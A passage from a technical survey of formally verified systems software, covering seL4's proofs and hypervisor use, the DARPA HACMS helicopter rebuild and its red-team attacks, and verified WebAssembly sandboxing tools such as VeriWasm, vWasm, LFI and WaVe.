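The two machine-code proofs come from Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. The newest result is for 64-bit Arm (AArch64). A talk at the seL4 Summit (2024) reported that functional correctness was finished, with the security proofs still to come. The company Proofcraft then proved integrity and, by August 2026, confidentiality, as it announced in *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. Barry (2026), who works at Proofcraft, explains that the extension was difficult because the contents of virtual processors and floating-point units sit in physical registers, where they may remain after the kernel has switched to another program. The proof had to account for this leftover data.

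seL4's proofs apply only when it runs on one processor core. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) limits the claim that seL4 is the world's most highly assured kernel to that case. The proofs assume that nothing interferes while the kernel runs, but kernel code on a second core could change the same data halfway through an operation. Developers have found defects in the existing multicore version. Proofcraft is working on a *multikernel*, in which each core has its own copy of the kernel, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the end of that project for the third quarter of 2028. Concurrent kernels can also be verified. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions CertiKOS, a verified framework for such kernels.

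Another version of seL4 controls processor time. It is meant for *mixed-criticality* systems, in which vital and less important programs share a processor. In Heiser's example, a vital control program runs for 20 milliseconds in every 100. If the control program always had priority, the computer might lose network packets while it ran. If the network driver had priority without a limit, a faulty driver could stop the control program from ever finishing. This version of seL4 can let the driver interrupt the control program but limit the driver to 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves 80% of the processor for everything else. Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for RISC-V in 2026 and is now working on the one for 64-bit Arm. Work on these proofs also uncovered several of the problems that version 16.0.0 fixed.

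seL4 is already in commercial use. NIO has sold electric cars that run it since 2024, starting with the ONVO L60, and MEP uses it in a system for communication between aircraft and the ground. Heiser also reports its use in national security systems. These products benefit from the theorems only if they use a verified configuration and satisfy the assumptions. Adoption has been slow because seL4 comes without a file system, networking or device drivers. Most successful users have either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of their university, UNSW Sydney. Newer operating systems built on seL4, such as the open-source LionsOS, supply the missing services.

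### Verified hypervisors

seL4 can also act as a *hypervisor*, which runs whole operating systems as guests, each in a virtual machine. Each guest has a *virtual machine monitor*, an ordinary program that provides the guest's virtual hardware. Heiser places the monitor outside the trusted computing base because the kernel prevents it from breaking isolation.

How much of this is proved depends on the processor. On 64-bit Arm, the proofs of integrity and confidentiality include virtual processors. The verified hypervisor configurations for 32-bit Arm have a proof only of functional correctness. On Intel processors, seL4's hypervisor features have no proof. The seL4 Foundation disclosed in July 2026 that, in versions 13.0.0 to 15.0.0 on Intel, a malicious monitor and a malicious guest working together could make the kernel jump to an address they chose and run their code with full privilege.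 The monitor was therefore part of the trusted computing base on those systems. An older defect, in the Intel hypervisor code since version 4.0.0, let a program crash the kernel. Mathieu Mirmont of Neutrality reported and fixed it, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025).

Neutrality is building Atoll, a hypervisor on seL4, for cloud providers that run several customers' software on one machine. It aims to extend seL4's correctness proof to prove that customers' workloads are isolated from one another. Such a proof would be about the service a customer buys, whereas seL4's own theorems are about components and capabilities.

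## Building a helicopter's software around a verified kernel: DARPA HACMS

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) research programme from 2012 to 2017. HACMS tried to protect vehicles from cyberattack by rebuilding their most critical software with formal methods. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the aircraft team had a budget of 18 million dollars over four and a half years. Its members were Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4; Boeing; the avionics company Rockwell Collins; the software company Galois; and the University of Minnesota.

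The team worked on two aircraft. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Only people with ties to Boeing could see its software, so the other researchers developed their tools on the SMACCMcopter, a small quadcopter whose design was open to everyone. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the helicopter.

### The first break-in

DARPA hired professional penetration testers, the red team, to attack both aircraft before anyone changed them. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), an account by the programme's managers, the attackers had six weeks, the source code and all the documents, but could only attack remotely. Everyone assumed the hardware worked correctly.

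The red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. The helicopter was almost as easy to compromise. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team did it within an hour, through configuration and memory faults involving third-party components. The team could then have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere.

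The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls. The mission computer exchanges messages with the ground station, runs the camera and passes commands to the flight computer. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the project's final report, reports that the mission computer originally ran about 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. This software had no internal barriers, so an attacker who exploited an error in the camera code could also send commands to the flight computer.

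### Four steps from one program to several

Rewriting and verifying all 87,000 lines was out of the question. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* compares what the team did instead to reinforcing an old building against earthquakes, and divides the work into four steps:

1. Put all the old software, including Linux, into one virtual machine on seL4. This adds no security by itself, because an attacker who breaks in still controls everything the old software controlled.
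2. Split the software into several virtual machines and connect them only where they need to communicate. An attacker who takes over one machine then has to get through a narrow interface to affect another.
3. Replace the most important virtual machines with native components, which are small programs that run on seL4 without Linux. This leaves an attacker much less code to exploit.
4. Work out what the whole system guarantees, given the connections and the quality of each component.

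Boeing needed a new processor board for the first step, because the helicopter's old Pentium-M lacked the virtualization features that seL4 requires. Its engineers then split the mission software into flight control and camera control, and rewrote the flight part as native components. The camera part and the data recorder stayed in two Linux virtual machines, partly to save work and partly to give the red team somewhere to start its attacks.

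Most of the new components were written in Ivory, a programming language that Galois designed for the project. Ivory resembles C but has no null pointers, pointer arithmetic or variable-length arrays, which rules out the usual memory errors. A compiler turns Ivory programs into C. Boeing's engineers first simplified the old C++, for example by giving every data structure a fixed size, and then translated it into Ivory.

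The rebuilt mission computer first flew in July 2015. Fisher and her co-managers report that the safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

### Why only authenticated commands reach the flight computer

The central security property was that only correctly authenticated commands from the ground station reach the flight computer. The quadcopter's mission computer, in the simplified form that *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* presents, is the easiest place to see how the design achieves it. It has a radio driver, a cryptography component, a driver for the bus that leads to the flight computer, and a Linux virtual machine with the camera and Wi-Fi software. These are the only connections:

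radio driver ↔ cryptography component ↔ bus driver ↔ flight computer

Linux virtual machine ↔ cryptography component

The argument runs backwards from the flight computer:

- A command can reach the flight computer only through the bus driver, because no other component has access to the bus.
- The bus driver can receive commands only from the cryptography component, because nothing else has a connection to it.
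- The cryptography component forwards a command only if it passes authentication with the secret key.
- No other component can read the key or alter the check, because none of them has access to the cryptography component's memory.

Three of these statements follow from the connections, if the kernel enforces those connections. The third statement is the only one that depends on what a component's code does, so the cryptography component must be trusted. The argument also assumes that nobody can guess the key.

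The radio driver doesn't need to be trusted. An attacker who takes it over can drop, change or invent packets, but without the key can't produce one that passes authentication. The Linux virtual machine can send messages to the cryptography component but can't reach the bus.

The article treats only the cryptography component as trusted, but the bus driver seems to meet Wagner's definition too, because a faulty driver could put a command on the bus that nobody sent. On the quadcopter, this driver was handwritten C.

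On the helicopter, authenticated commands also go through an authority manager, which enforces a NATO protocol called STANAG 4586. The protocol gives each ground station a level of control. Level 3 allows it to operate the camera, level 4 to navigate the aircraft, and level 5 also to launch and land it. The authority manager forwards a command to the flight software only if the sender's level permits it.

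The helicopter also has a mode in which it circles whatever the camera is pointed at. The camera software is supposed to influence the flight in this mode, so isolation can't prevent that. Boeing therefore added a *geofence*, a component that compares the helicopter's position and velocity with the edges of a permitted rectangle. If the helicopter is about to cross an edge, the geofence makes it loiter inside. The geofence also rejects any uploaded route that would leave the rectangle.

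### From boxes and arrows to kernel objects

The argument above is about a diagram of components and connections, which have to be built in seL4 from kernel objects and capabilities. If a mistake in the configuration mapped a page of the cryptography component's memory into the Linux virtual machine, Linux could read the key. A system of this size contains tens of thousands of objects and capabilities, too many to check reliably by hand, so the team generated the configuration from the diagram.

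The engineers described the system in AADL (Architecture Analysis and Design Language), which records the components, their connections and their timing but not their code. A tool called Trusted Build translated this description into the input for CAmkES, a component platform for seL4. CAmkES offers three kinds of connection:

- A *remote procedure call* lets one component call a function in another. CAmkES builds it from an endpoint.
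- A *dataport* is memory that two components share.
- An *event* is a signal without content.

CAmkES uses these connections to generate the code that packs and sends the messages. It also generates the capDL file that the startup program uses to set up the kernel's objects and capabilities.

All this generated code would normally add to the trusted computing base, so CAmkES also generates proofs, which Isabelle checks. One kind of proof covers the message code. It shows that when a component calls a generated function f to use a function g in another component, the effect is the same as calling g directly.

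Another proof compares the capDL file with the diagram. Group the kernel objects by the component they belong to, and draw an edge from component X to component Y if some object of X has authority over some object of Y. Leaving out edges inside a component, the proof establishes that

edges of the capDL file = edges of the CAmkES description.

Every path between components in the file is therefore also in the description. seL4's authority confinement theorem implies that no path missing from the description can appear later.

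This chain had gaps when *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* appeared in 2018. The team had demonstrated the message proofs for only one type of remote procedure call. The proof about the startup program covered a precise model of the program rather than its code. Cofer and colleagues add that most of Trusted Build had not been formally verified, so the step from AADL to CAmkES depended on the tool being simple enough for people to check.

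### Checking what the components tell each other

A configuration determines which components can communicate, not what they send. To reason about the content of messages, the team gave components *contracts*. A contract lists what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its behaviour in return. A tool called AGREE (Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment) then tries to prove that the contracts together imply a property of the whole system. With A for the system's assumptions about its surroundings, G₁ to Gₙ for the components' guarantees and G for the system property, it has to show that

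A and G₁ and … and Gₙ together imply G.

If AGREE can't find a proof, it looks for a counterexample, a sequence of events in which every component satisfies its contract but the system still violates G.

On the helicopter, the authentication component guarantees that every request for control names a level from 1 to 5. The authority manager assumes this and guarantees that it forwards a message only if the current level permits that type of message. AGREE used contracts like these to prove that whenever the flight software receives a navigation command, the current level is 4.

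This result assumes that each component's code satisfies its contract, which still has to be shown by further proof or by testing. The model behind the result also simplified the helicopter's software. It assumed that components never interrupt one another and that a new message overwrites an unread one instead of joining a queue. Rockwell Collins acknowledges that both assumptions were false. Its engineers argued that the first did no harm, because each component runs only briefly between long pauses. They claimed only that the proof still gave some assurance despite the second. The model also left out the list of ground stations that Boeing's software allows to take control.

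A second tool, Resolute, checked the structure of the design. To support the claim that the quadcopter executes only unmodified commands from the ground station, it traced the paths through the AADL model to confirm that commands go through decryption before anything executes them. A separate branch of the argument covered whether the encryption itself was correct, and that required evidence from outside Resolute.

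### The attacks on the rebuilt aircraft

The red team returned after each of the programme's three phases and again had six weeks and full access to the source code. After the first phase, it attacked the quadcopter remotely and failed to break in.

For the second phase, DARPA made the test much harder by giving the attackers root access (full administrator rights) in the Linux virtual machine that ran the camera software. They could now run any program there without first breaking into Linux. This is close to a physical test of the theorem's "for every U", although six weeks of attacks can try only a tiny fraction of the possible programs. The attackers could destroy the camera application, but according to Fisher and colleagues they couldn't get out of their partition or disrupt the flight.

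A demonstration in April 2017 compared two versions of the quadcopter's software. In both, the attacker entered the Linux virtual machine over Wi-Fi. In the insecure version, a vulnerability let him read memory outside the virtual machine. He found the cryptographic keys, replaced them with his own and landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". In the secure version, he saw only blank memory where the keys had been. He then started a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the computer is overloaded. Linux and the camera software crashed, but the quadcopter kept flying and responding to its operator. The operator restarted the virtual machine within seconds.

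The helicopter's final demonstration flight took place on 9 February 2017 and included two attacks from on board.

The first attack came through the USB socket that normally holds the data recorder's memory stick. The red team had prepared a Raspberry Pi Zero, a computer small enough to pass for a maintenance device, which acted as a keyboard and typed commands to fold the camera away. This worked on the old software. On the new software, the virus stayed in the data recorder's virtual machine and never reached the camera. The recorder and the camera software shared a message channel, so the kernel alone didn't rule out every effect of one on the other, but it limited the virus to what it could do by sending messages.

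The second attack simulated a camera shipped with malicious software. Boeing changed the camera software so that it always reported a target outside the permitted area, and the operator then told the helicopter to circle the camera's target. Isolation did not help, because the camera software was only sending the kind of message it was supposed to send. The geofence stopped the helicopter before it crossed the boundary.

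Cofer and colleagues report that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. In its final report, the team also listed no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components it had assessed, and called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack". This is strong evidence by the standards of security testing, since the attackers had the source code and a foothold inside the system. They had also reported problems to the developers throughout the project, so the design they tested had already benefited from their advice. But as Anderson objected about tiger teams, a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would succeed.

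### DARPA's version of the story

DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, makes larger claims than the technical reports support. It says the agency was willing to risk the lives of two test pilots on board while the red team tried to hack the helicopter in flight. The final report describes two prepared attacks, one of them written by Boeing. It also describes a safety pilot who could switch off the autonomous system and fly by hand, which kept the flight safe whatever the mission computer did.

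No theorem guaranteed that the attackers would remain in their partition on the helicopter, although DARPA also writes that this was "mathematically guaranteed". The helicopter's new mission computer had an Intel Core i7 processor, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, published more than a year after the flight, lists seL4's complete set of proofs only for 32-bit Arm processors. The quadcopter had a 32-bit Arm processor, but it used the kernel's virtualization features, for which the article lists only functional correctness. The helicopter's successful defence is therefore evidence about how a carefully designed kernel performs under attack, not an application of the isolation theorems.

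The case study's claim that nobody has hacked the system "to this day" rests partly on a public challenge. On 6 August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and invited people to attack it. Gernot (2021), in an announcement on an seL4 mailing list, wrote that the kernel's enforcement had comprehensively defeated the attackers. The red team's six weeks with source code and root access are much better evidence, because neither the announcement nor the case study says how many people tried at DEF CON, for how long or by what methods.

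### What the team did not prove

No one proved the argument about authenticated commands as a single theorem about the finished aircraft. Separate theorems covered the kernel and its configuration, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that their connection to the security analysis of the whole system remained informal.

The weakest statement in that argument is about the cryptography component's code. The team wrote this component in Ivory, which prevents memory errors but not mistakes in logic. If a programmer had reversed the test for a valid message, the program would still have compiled, and the component would have forwarded only the invalid commands.

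Even Ivory's memory safety is less certain than some accounts suggest. Fisher and colleagues write that the team proved the quadcopter memory safe, but the project's final report describes a formal proof that Ivory programs compile to memory-safe C as unfinished. Ivory programs can also divide by zero or produce numbers too large for their type. The compiler inserts checks for these errors. The quadcopter's flight software contained about 2,500 such checks, and the developers still hoped to prove that the checks never fail.

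The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a correctness proof, because the hardware required it. Boeing used Ivory to rewrite the code that follows waypoints and handles input and output, but kept the old C code for the innermost control loop. Some VxWorks functions need to be passed a null pointer, which Ivory forbids, so the engineers got around the rule by passing the number zero, which the C code treats as a null pointer. The team accepted an unverified operating system here because the mission computer stands between the flight computer and the outside world. This makes a flaw in the flight computer harder to reach, but the helicopter still depends on the flight computer to fly.

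The team showed one component with stronger assurance only in simulation and never flew it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company SpiralGen used transformations proved correct to generate its code, which determines whether the helicopter is on the ground. A wrong answer can make the helicopter lose control, and Boeing judged it too risky to demonstrate a compromised version near the ground.

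Drivers caused the most trouble during development, even with no attacker involved. On the quadcopter, a communication driver failed to clear an interrupt, the signal a device sends when it needs the processor to respond. Under heavy load the same interrupt kept returning, other tasks missed their turns and the quadcopter failed. Finding and fixing the fault took at least a month of one person's work, and the developers finished two weeks before a demonstration. In another case, a clock driver ran 33% slow. The kernel's isolation proofs don't rule out faults like these.

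Cofer and colleagues also chose to let an authorised user give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, because designers can't foresee what a military operator may need to do. An attacker who steals an operator's identity can therefore give any command too. The design doesn't protect against radio jamming, which can stop legitimate commands from arriving.

### The work since HACMS

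Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that a US defence authorisation act directed the Department of Defense to study the HACMS tools. DARPA funded two further programmes that build on them. The first, CASE, aimed to make security part of a system's design from the start. In *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*, Cofer (2022) describes tools that alter an AADL model automatically to counter a threat and that generate high-assurance components from specifications.

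The second programme, PROVERS, has returned to aircraft with existing software. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports the first results from the programme's INSPECTA team. The team took RapidEdge, Collins Aerospace software that lets several small unmanned aircraft carry out a mission together, and ran it unmodified in a Linux virtual machine on seL4. A development board ran the virtual machine, while other computers simulated the aircraft and their sensors. The software completed a simulated surveillance mission with several aircraft.

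RapidEdge needs more than one processor core, but seL4's multikernel was unfinished. The team therefore put one virtual machine on seL4 and left two of RapidEdge's applications in the simulator.

INSPECTA had completed the equivalent of the first of the helicopter project's four steps. Cofer lists security benefits, including a single interface between the virtual machine and the outside. But the mission planning and the code that communicates with the autopilot are in the same virtual machine, so an attacker who takes over RapidEdge can still send the autopilot anything that RapidEdge can. The team plans to add a firewall, a network guard, a monitor for unusual behaviour and a separate virtual machine for new functions.

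The proofs have improved since the helicopter flew. Proofcraft's recent security proofs cover 64-bit Arm processors like the one on INSPECTA's board. The isolation theorems that the Little Bird lacked could therefore apply to a mission computer of this type, but for now only on a single core, and RapidEdge needs more than one.

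## WebAssembly sandboxes and the checking of compiled code

On the HACMS helicopter, seL4 used the processor's memory-protection hardware to isolate the camera software from everything else. This kind of protection slows communication between components, because the processor has to switch between protected areas each time. A browser may call a font library thousands of times while it draws one page, so its developers would rather run the library inside the browser's own process, where calls are fast. But the hardware then no longer stops a faulty library from overwriting the browser's data.

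*Software fault isolation* (SFI) puts the barrier into the library's code instead. A compiler adds instructions that keep every memory access and jump inside a *sandbox*, a region where code can access only its own memory and call only the functions it is given. Wahbe and colleagues introduced the technique in 1993, and *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"), by Johnson, Thien and colleagues, traces its history since then.

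One way to confine a memory access to the sandbox is to overwrite part of its address. Suppose addresses have eight bits and the sandbox consists of the sixteen addresses that start with 0100. Before each access, the added instructions keep the last four bits and set the first four to 0100. An address already inside the sandbox, such as 0100 0111, stays the same, while 1011 0111, which is outside, becomes 0100 0111. The program may then read the wrong data, but only from its own memory.

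This works only if the program can't jump past the added instructions. Google's Native Client, which ran downloaded machine code in the Chrome browser, prevented this by dividing code into 32-byte bundles. Computed jumps could land only at the start of a bundle, and each check had to be in the same bundle as the instruction it protected. A small program called a *verifier* rejected any compiled code that broke these rules. Only the verifier had to be correct, so Chrome could run the output of any compiler. In 2012, Morrisett and colleagues built RockSalt, a verifier for Native Client code with a machine-checked proof that included the decoding of x86 instructions from raw bytes.

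### WebAssembly's isolation rules

WebAssembly, announced in 2015, is an instruction set for a virtual computer. Programmers compile C, C++, Rust and many other languages to it, and a second compiler turns that code into instructions for a real processor. Its designers made it for browsers, but the network companies Fastly and Cloudflare also use it to run many customers' programs in one process.

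A WebAssembly program consists of modules, and three rules keep a module in its sandbox:

- **Memory.** A module has a *linear memory*, an array of bytes numbered from zero. Its load and store instructions can refer only to positions in this array. Local and global variables are kept elsewhere, and the module reaches them with different instructions.
- **Control flow.** Within a function, a module can jump only to labels of the blocks and loops that enclose the jump. To call a function that it chooses while running, it gives a position in a table of functions. A check then confirms that the position exists and that the function has the expected type, such as "takes two integers and returns one".
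- **Imports.** A module can affect the outside world only through functions that the surrounding program, the *host*, has supplied as imports. A module with no imports can calculate but can't open a file or send a message.

These rules protect the host from the module, but *MSWasm* (Michael, Gollamudi and colleagues, 2022) points out that faulty C code can still corrupt memory inside its sandbox.

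### Replacing a bounds check with empty address space

A load instruction in WebAssembly contains a fixed offset o and takes an index i that the program computes while running. When the program reads a field of a record, for example, i could be the record's starting position and o the distance from there to the field. If the linear memory begins at the real address B, the processor reads from B + i + o.

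The obvious way to make this safe is to compare i + o with the size of the memory before every access, but so many comparisons would slow the program down. Since i and o are both unsigned 32-bit numbers, the compiler can use their limits instead:

0 ≤ i + o ≤ 2 × (2³² − 1) = 2³³ − 2 < 2³³ bytes = 8 GiB.

Every access must therefore start less than 8 GiB above B. Lucet, a compiler that Fastly used, reserved 8 GiB of addresses for each module. The first 4 GiB held the linear memory, and the other 4 GiB were *guard pages*, addresses where the hardware blocks reads and writes. If i is 2³² − 1 and o is 72, the sum is 2³² + 71, which is in the guard pages, so the hardware stops the program. The compiled code needs no comparison, and the guard pages use addresses but no physical memory.

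The argument depends on i being below 2³². Registers hold 64 bits, so the upper half of the register containing i must be zero. On x86-64, any instruction that writes the lower half of a register also clears the upper half. Often an earlier calculation has already done this, so the compiler doesn't need to add an instruction.

### How an optimising compiler can lose a check

WebAssembly compilers usually add safety checks before optimising, so that they can remove redundant ones. But a faulty optimisation can also remove or weaken a necessary check.

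A compiler can break the sandbox by treating an unsigned index as signed. A 32-bit value of all ones is 4,294,967,295 if unsigned and −1 if signed. If the compiler widens it to 64 bits as a signed number, the processor adds −1 to the base address B instead of 4,294,967,295. The access can then fall just below the linear memory instead of in the guard pages above it. A reviewer would not find this error by looking for a missing bounds comparison, because the design uses guard pages instead of comparisons.

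Reordering instructions can be just as harmful. To choose among several cases, a program may look up its next destination in a table. The code should check that the index is within the table, read the entry and then jump. Johnson and colleagues describe a Lucet optimisation that moved the read ahead of the check. This is harmless if the index is always valid, but a hostile program could choose an index that makes the processor read memory outside the table.

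Compiler bugs rarely become security problems in ordinary software, because only very unusual code triggers them. In a sandbox, however, the attacker writes the code and can make it as unusual as necessary. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) gives examples of such bugs, including ones in Chrome, Safari, Lucet and Wasmtime, a widely used program for running WebAssembly outside browsers.

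Anderson's 1972 study required someone to certify the compiler or independently check its output. Researchers have since done both for sandboxes. They need to prove only that the compiled program stays inside its sandbox, which is much less than proving that the translation is correct. Even a mistranslated program can't harm anything outside the sandbox if it stays inside.

### Checking the compiled program: VeriWasm

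VeriWasm, which Johnson and colleagues published in 2021, checks whether the x86-64 code that Lucet produces can leave its sandbox. It analyzes the code without running it, tracking what is known about each register and stack variable. For linear memory, it labels each value "base" (the start of the memory), "bounded" (below 2³²) or "unknown".

Consider a function that loads from the address rdi + rax + 72, where rdi and rax are registers:

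1. When the function starts, rdi has the label "base" and rax is "unknown".
2. An instruction copies the lower half of rax onto itself. This clears the upper half, so rax becomes "bounded".
3. VeriWasm accepts the load, because it adds two bounded values to the base.

Without the second step, VeriWasm would reject the program, even if rax never held a large number. VeriWasm checks accesses to the stack and to global variables similarly, and confirms that jumps, calls and returns go only to permitted places. It analyses one function at a time and assumes that any call may change any register.

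VeriWasm doesn't enforce all of WebAssembly's rules. It lets a module call a function of the wrong type if that function has passed the checks. The function may misinterpret its arguments, but it can't use them to leave the sandbox. Ignoring function types makes the analysis much simpler.

The theorem, proved in Coq, is

for every program p, if verify(p) = safe, then p never gets stuck.

A program is "stuck" when the mathematical model of the processor has no next state for it. The model defines no next state for an instruction that would break out of the sandbox, so a program that can always take another step never breaks out. While working on the proof, the researchers found several serious flaws in early versions of VeriWasm. For instance, VeriWasm had failed to stop a function from claiming so much stack space at once that it skipped over the guard pages.

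The proof takes up about 500 lines of a Coq development of about 1,800. It covers the analysis but not the disassembler that decodes the machine code, the step that maps out each function's possible paths, or the translation into the model's 19 instructions. The proof applies to a version of the analysis written in Coq, but the tool itself is about 3,000 lines of Rust, so users have to trust that the two match.

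Johnson and colleagues tested VeriWasm on 119 modules, including two libraries from Firefox and 103 programs that Fastly's customers were running, and it accepted all of them. Checking the Firefox libraries took 0.12 and 7.9 seconds. The Fastly programs took a median of 1.85 seconds, but the slowest took about three minutes. This is fast enough for software that developers rebuild every night, but too slow for a browser that compiles code as a page loads. VeriWasm also caught all 11 bugs collected from Lucet and older sandboxing systems.

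Bosamiya and colleagues report that VeriWasm failed to detect CVE-2021-32629, a sandbox escape in Lucet and Wasmtime, because its specification modelled signed numbers incorrectly. The proof was valid for a model that did not match the processor's behaviour.

### Proving that the compiler confines everything: vWasm

Bosamiya and colleagues removed the need for a separate check by writing a compiler, vWasm, that provably confines every program it compiles. It has three stages:

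1. The *front end* translates WebAssembly into an internal language. Nobody has to verify or trust it.
2. The *sandboxing pass* adds whatever checks the code needs. This is the stage with the proof.
3. The *printer* writes the result as x86-64 assembly code. It has no proof, but it is a nearly word-for-word translation that people can inspect.

The front end may contain any number of bugs, because the theorem covers whatever code it passes on. Write sandbox(c) for the result of the sandboxing pass on code c. If the pass produces a result and the program starts in a valid state, then

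for every c and every n, sandbox(c) has done nothing forbidden after n steps.

The sandboxing pass mostly uses the masking method described earlier to confine addresses. This departs from the WebAssembly standard, which requires a program to stop when it reads or writes outside its linear memory. After such an access, a program compiled by vWasm can instead continue and corrupt its own data. Masking does not affect valid accesses.

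The trusted parts are the proof assistant F* and the tools it depends on, the processor model, the theorem statement, the printer and the assembler. WebAssembly's definition doesn't need to be trusted, because the theorem is only about what the compiled code can access. A proof that the translation is correct would need that definition.

In an article for USENIX, an association for computer systems research, vWasm's developers say the work took about two person-years. The compiler has about 15,000 lines of code and proofs, about 3,500 of which prove the main theorem. For comparison, Johnson and colleagues report that the correctness proof of CompCert, a verified C compiler, took 100,000 lines and six person-years.

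Turning off vWasm's sandboxing pass changed the running time by only 0.2% across 30 benchmark programs. Programs compiled with vWasm were still slower than those compiled with unverified compilers, because vWasm's front end does little optimisation. Its developers could improve the front end without writing new proofs.

The same team also built rWasm, which translates WebAssembly into the safe part of Rust and then compiles it with the ordinary Rust compiler. Building rWasm took one person-month, and the code it produces runs about as fast as code from other WebAssembly compilers. But its safety depends on the Rust compiler, which is large and has no such proof.

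### Making the verifier simple enough to prove automatically: LFI

VeriWasm needs a complicated analysis because Lucet may move its checks around. Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a system for 64-bit Arm processors, avoids that analysis by restricting the code its verifier accepts. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (Sotoudeh and Yedidia, 2025) describes the verifier as a list of allowed instructions. A program may contain only these instructions, in any order.

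With LFI, programmers compile their code directly to Arm instructions, without WebAssembly, using a modified compiler that reserves two registers. Register x21 holds the start address of a 4 GiB sandbox, and no allowed instruction can change it. Register x18 holds the address for most memory accesses. A program can set x18 only with an instruction that takes the upper 32 bits from x21 and the lower 32 bits from another register, so x18 always points into the sandbox.

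Because the instructions can come in any order, a proof can deal with each one separately. Let I be a condition on the registers, including that x21 holds the start of the sandbox and that x18 points into the sandbox or just beside it, where unmapped memory stops any access. For every allowed instruction that starts in a state satisfying I, the proof establishes two facts:

- no access outside the sandbox succeeds, and
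- either I still holds afterwards or the program has ended.

If a program starts in a state satisfying I, it follows by induction that no sequence of allowed instructions can break out.

People had to write only about 20 lines for condition I. A program then went through all 2³² possible Arm instructions, about 4.3 billion, and passed each allowed one to an automatic solver along with Arm's formal description of what it does. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two versions. Earlier versions of LFI contained errors because some allowed instructions changed registers in ways its developers hadn't expected. No such errors turned up in the finished proof, but the work exposed mistakes and omissions in LFI's written specification.

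The proof also had to allow for uncertainty about the hardware. A write can straddle the boundary between a forbidden address and one that belongs to the host, and Arm doesn't always specify whether the processor stops such a write before or after changing the host's byte. Sotoudeh and Yedidia therefore proved that the sandbox holds even if the processor always stops the write as late as possible.

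| System | What the proof covers | What users still have to trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriWasm | Every program that the analysis accepts | Disassembler, processor model, match between the Coq and Rust versions, runtime | Median of 1.85 seconds for each Fastly program |
| vWasm | Every program that the sandboxing pass produces | F* and its tools, processor model, printer, assembler, runtime | 0.2% of running time, two person-years of work |
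| LFI | Every sequence of allowed instructions | Arm's specification, the tools that interpret it, solver, runtime | About 20 hours of computing for each version |

None of these methods requires knowing what the sandboxed program is for. Johnson and colleagues couldn't explain why one Fastly program took three minutes to check, because its code was confidential, but they could still establish that the program would stay in its sandbox.

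### Proving the runtime's system calls safe: WaVe

A useful program also has to read files or send messages. It does this by calling a *runtime*, which creates the sandboxes and passes their requests to the operating system. The runtime can access the host's memory and files, so an error in it can break a sandbox's isolation even if the compiled code has been proved safe.

*WaVe* (Johnson, Laufer and colleagues) gives examples of such errors. Native Client's runtime checked that offset + length didn't exceed the size of a shared memory area, but the sum could become too large for the computer's integers and wrap around. In 32-bit arithmetic, 4,294,967,290 + 10 equals 4, which passes the check. Wasmer, a WebAssembly runtime, had a different fault. Its function for deleting directories checked the path the program supplied and worked out a safe version, but then passed the original path to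 the operating system. Eight similar functions correctly passed the safe version.

WaVe is a runtime with a proof that it doesn't make mistakes of this kind. It offers programs the 45 functions of the WebAssembly System Interface, a standard set of requests for files and other resources, along with a proposed extension for network access. The proof covers three properties:

- **Memory isolation.** When the runtime or the operating system reads or writes memory for a program, it uses only that program's linear memory.
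- **File isolation.** A program can reach only files in the directory assigned to it.
- **Network isolation.** A program can use only known protocols and connect only to addresses on a fixed list.

To prove these properties, the developers described each operating-system call by its *effects*. A call that reads a file into memory has the effect of writing a certain number of bytes at a certain address, which is all that matters for memory isolation. An automatic verifier collects the effects that each of the runtime's functions could cause and shows that if all effects were permitted before a program called the function, they are still permitted afterwards, whatever arguments the program supplied. Since no effects have occurred at the start, every sequence of calls is safe.

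The policy is 43 lines long, and the description of the operating systems, Linux and macOS, is 567. Together with other definitions and extensions to the verifier, these make up 1,357 lines that people have to trust, in addition to the verifier itself and the operating system. People don't have to trust the runtime's other 4,646 lines of code, because the verifier checks them.

In a test with the SQLite database, requests took 1.11 times as long through WaVe as through the operating system alone, compared with 1.59 times as long through Wasmtime. Johnson and colleagues attribute WaVe's speed partly to the simple code that verification required. WaVe was slower than Wasmtime at opening files, because it has to resolve symbolic links (files that point to other files).

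WaVe's proof assumes that each sandbox runs a single thread and that no other process changes the file system after WaVe checks a path and before the path is used. The proof also doesn't cover the code that loads a program into memory. Johnson and colleagues suggest combining WaVe with VeriWasm to cover both the compiled code and the runtime. But VeriWasm checks only code compiled by Lucet, and they tested WaVe with a different compiler, so nobody has yet joined the two proofs for one system.

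### Data that comes back from the sandbox: RLBox

Data that a host accepts from a sandbox can also harm the host. Suppose a browser gets the width of a picture from a sandboxed image library and uses it to decide how much of its own memory to fill. An attacker who controls the library could return an enormous number and make the browser overwrite its own data. The theorems above would still hold, because the library would never have left its sandbox.

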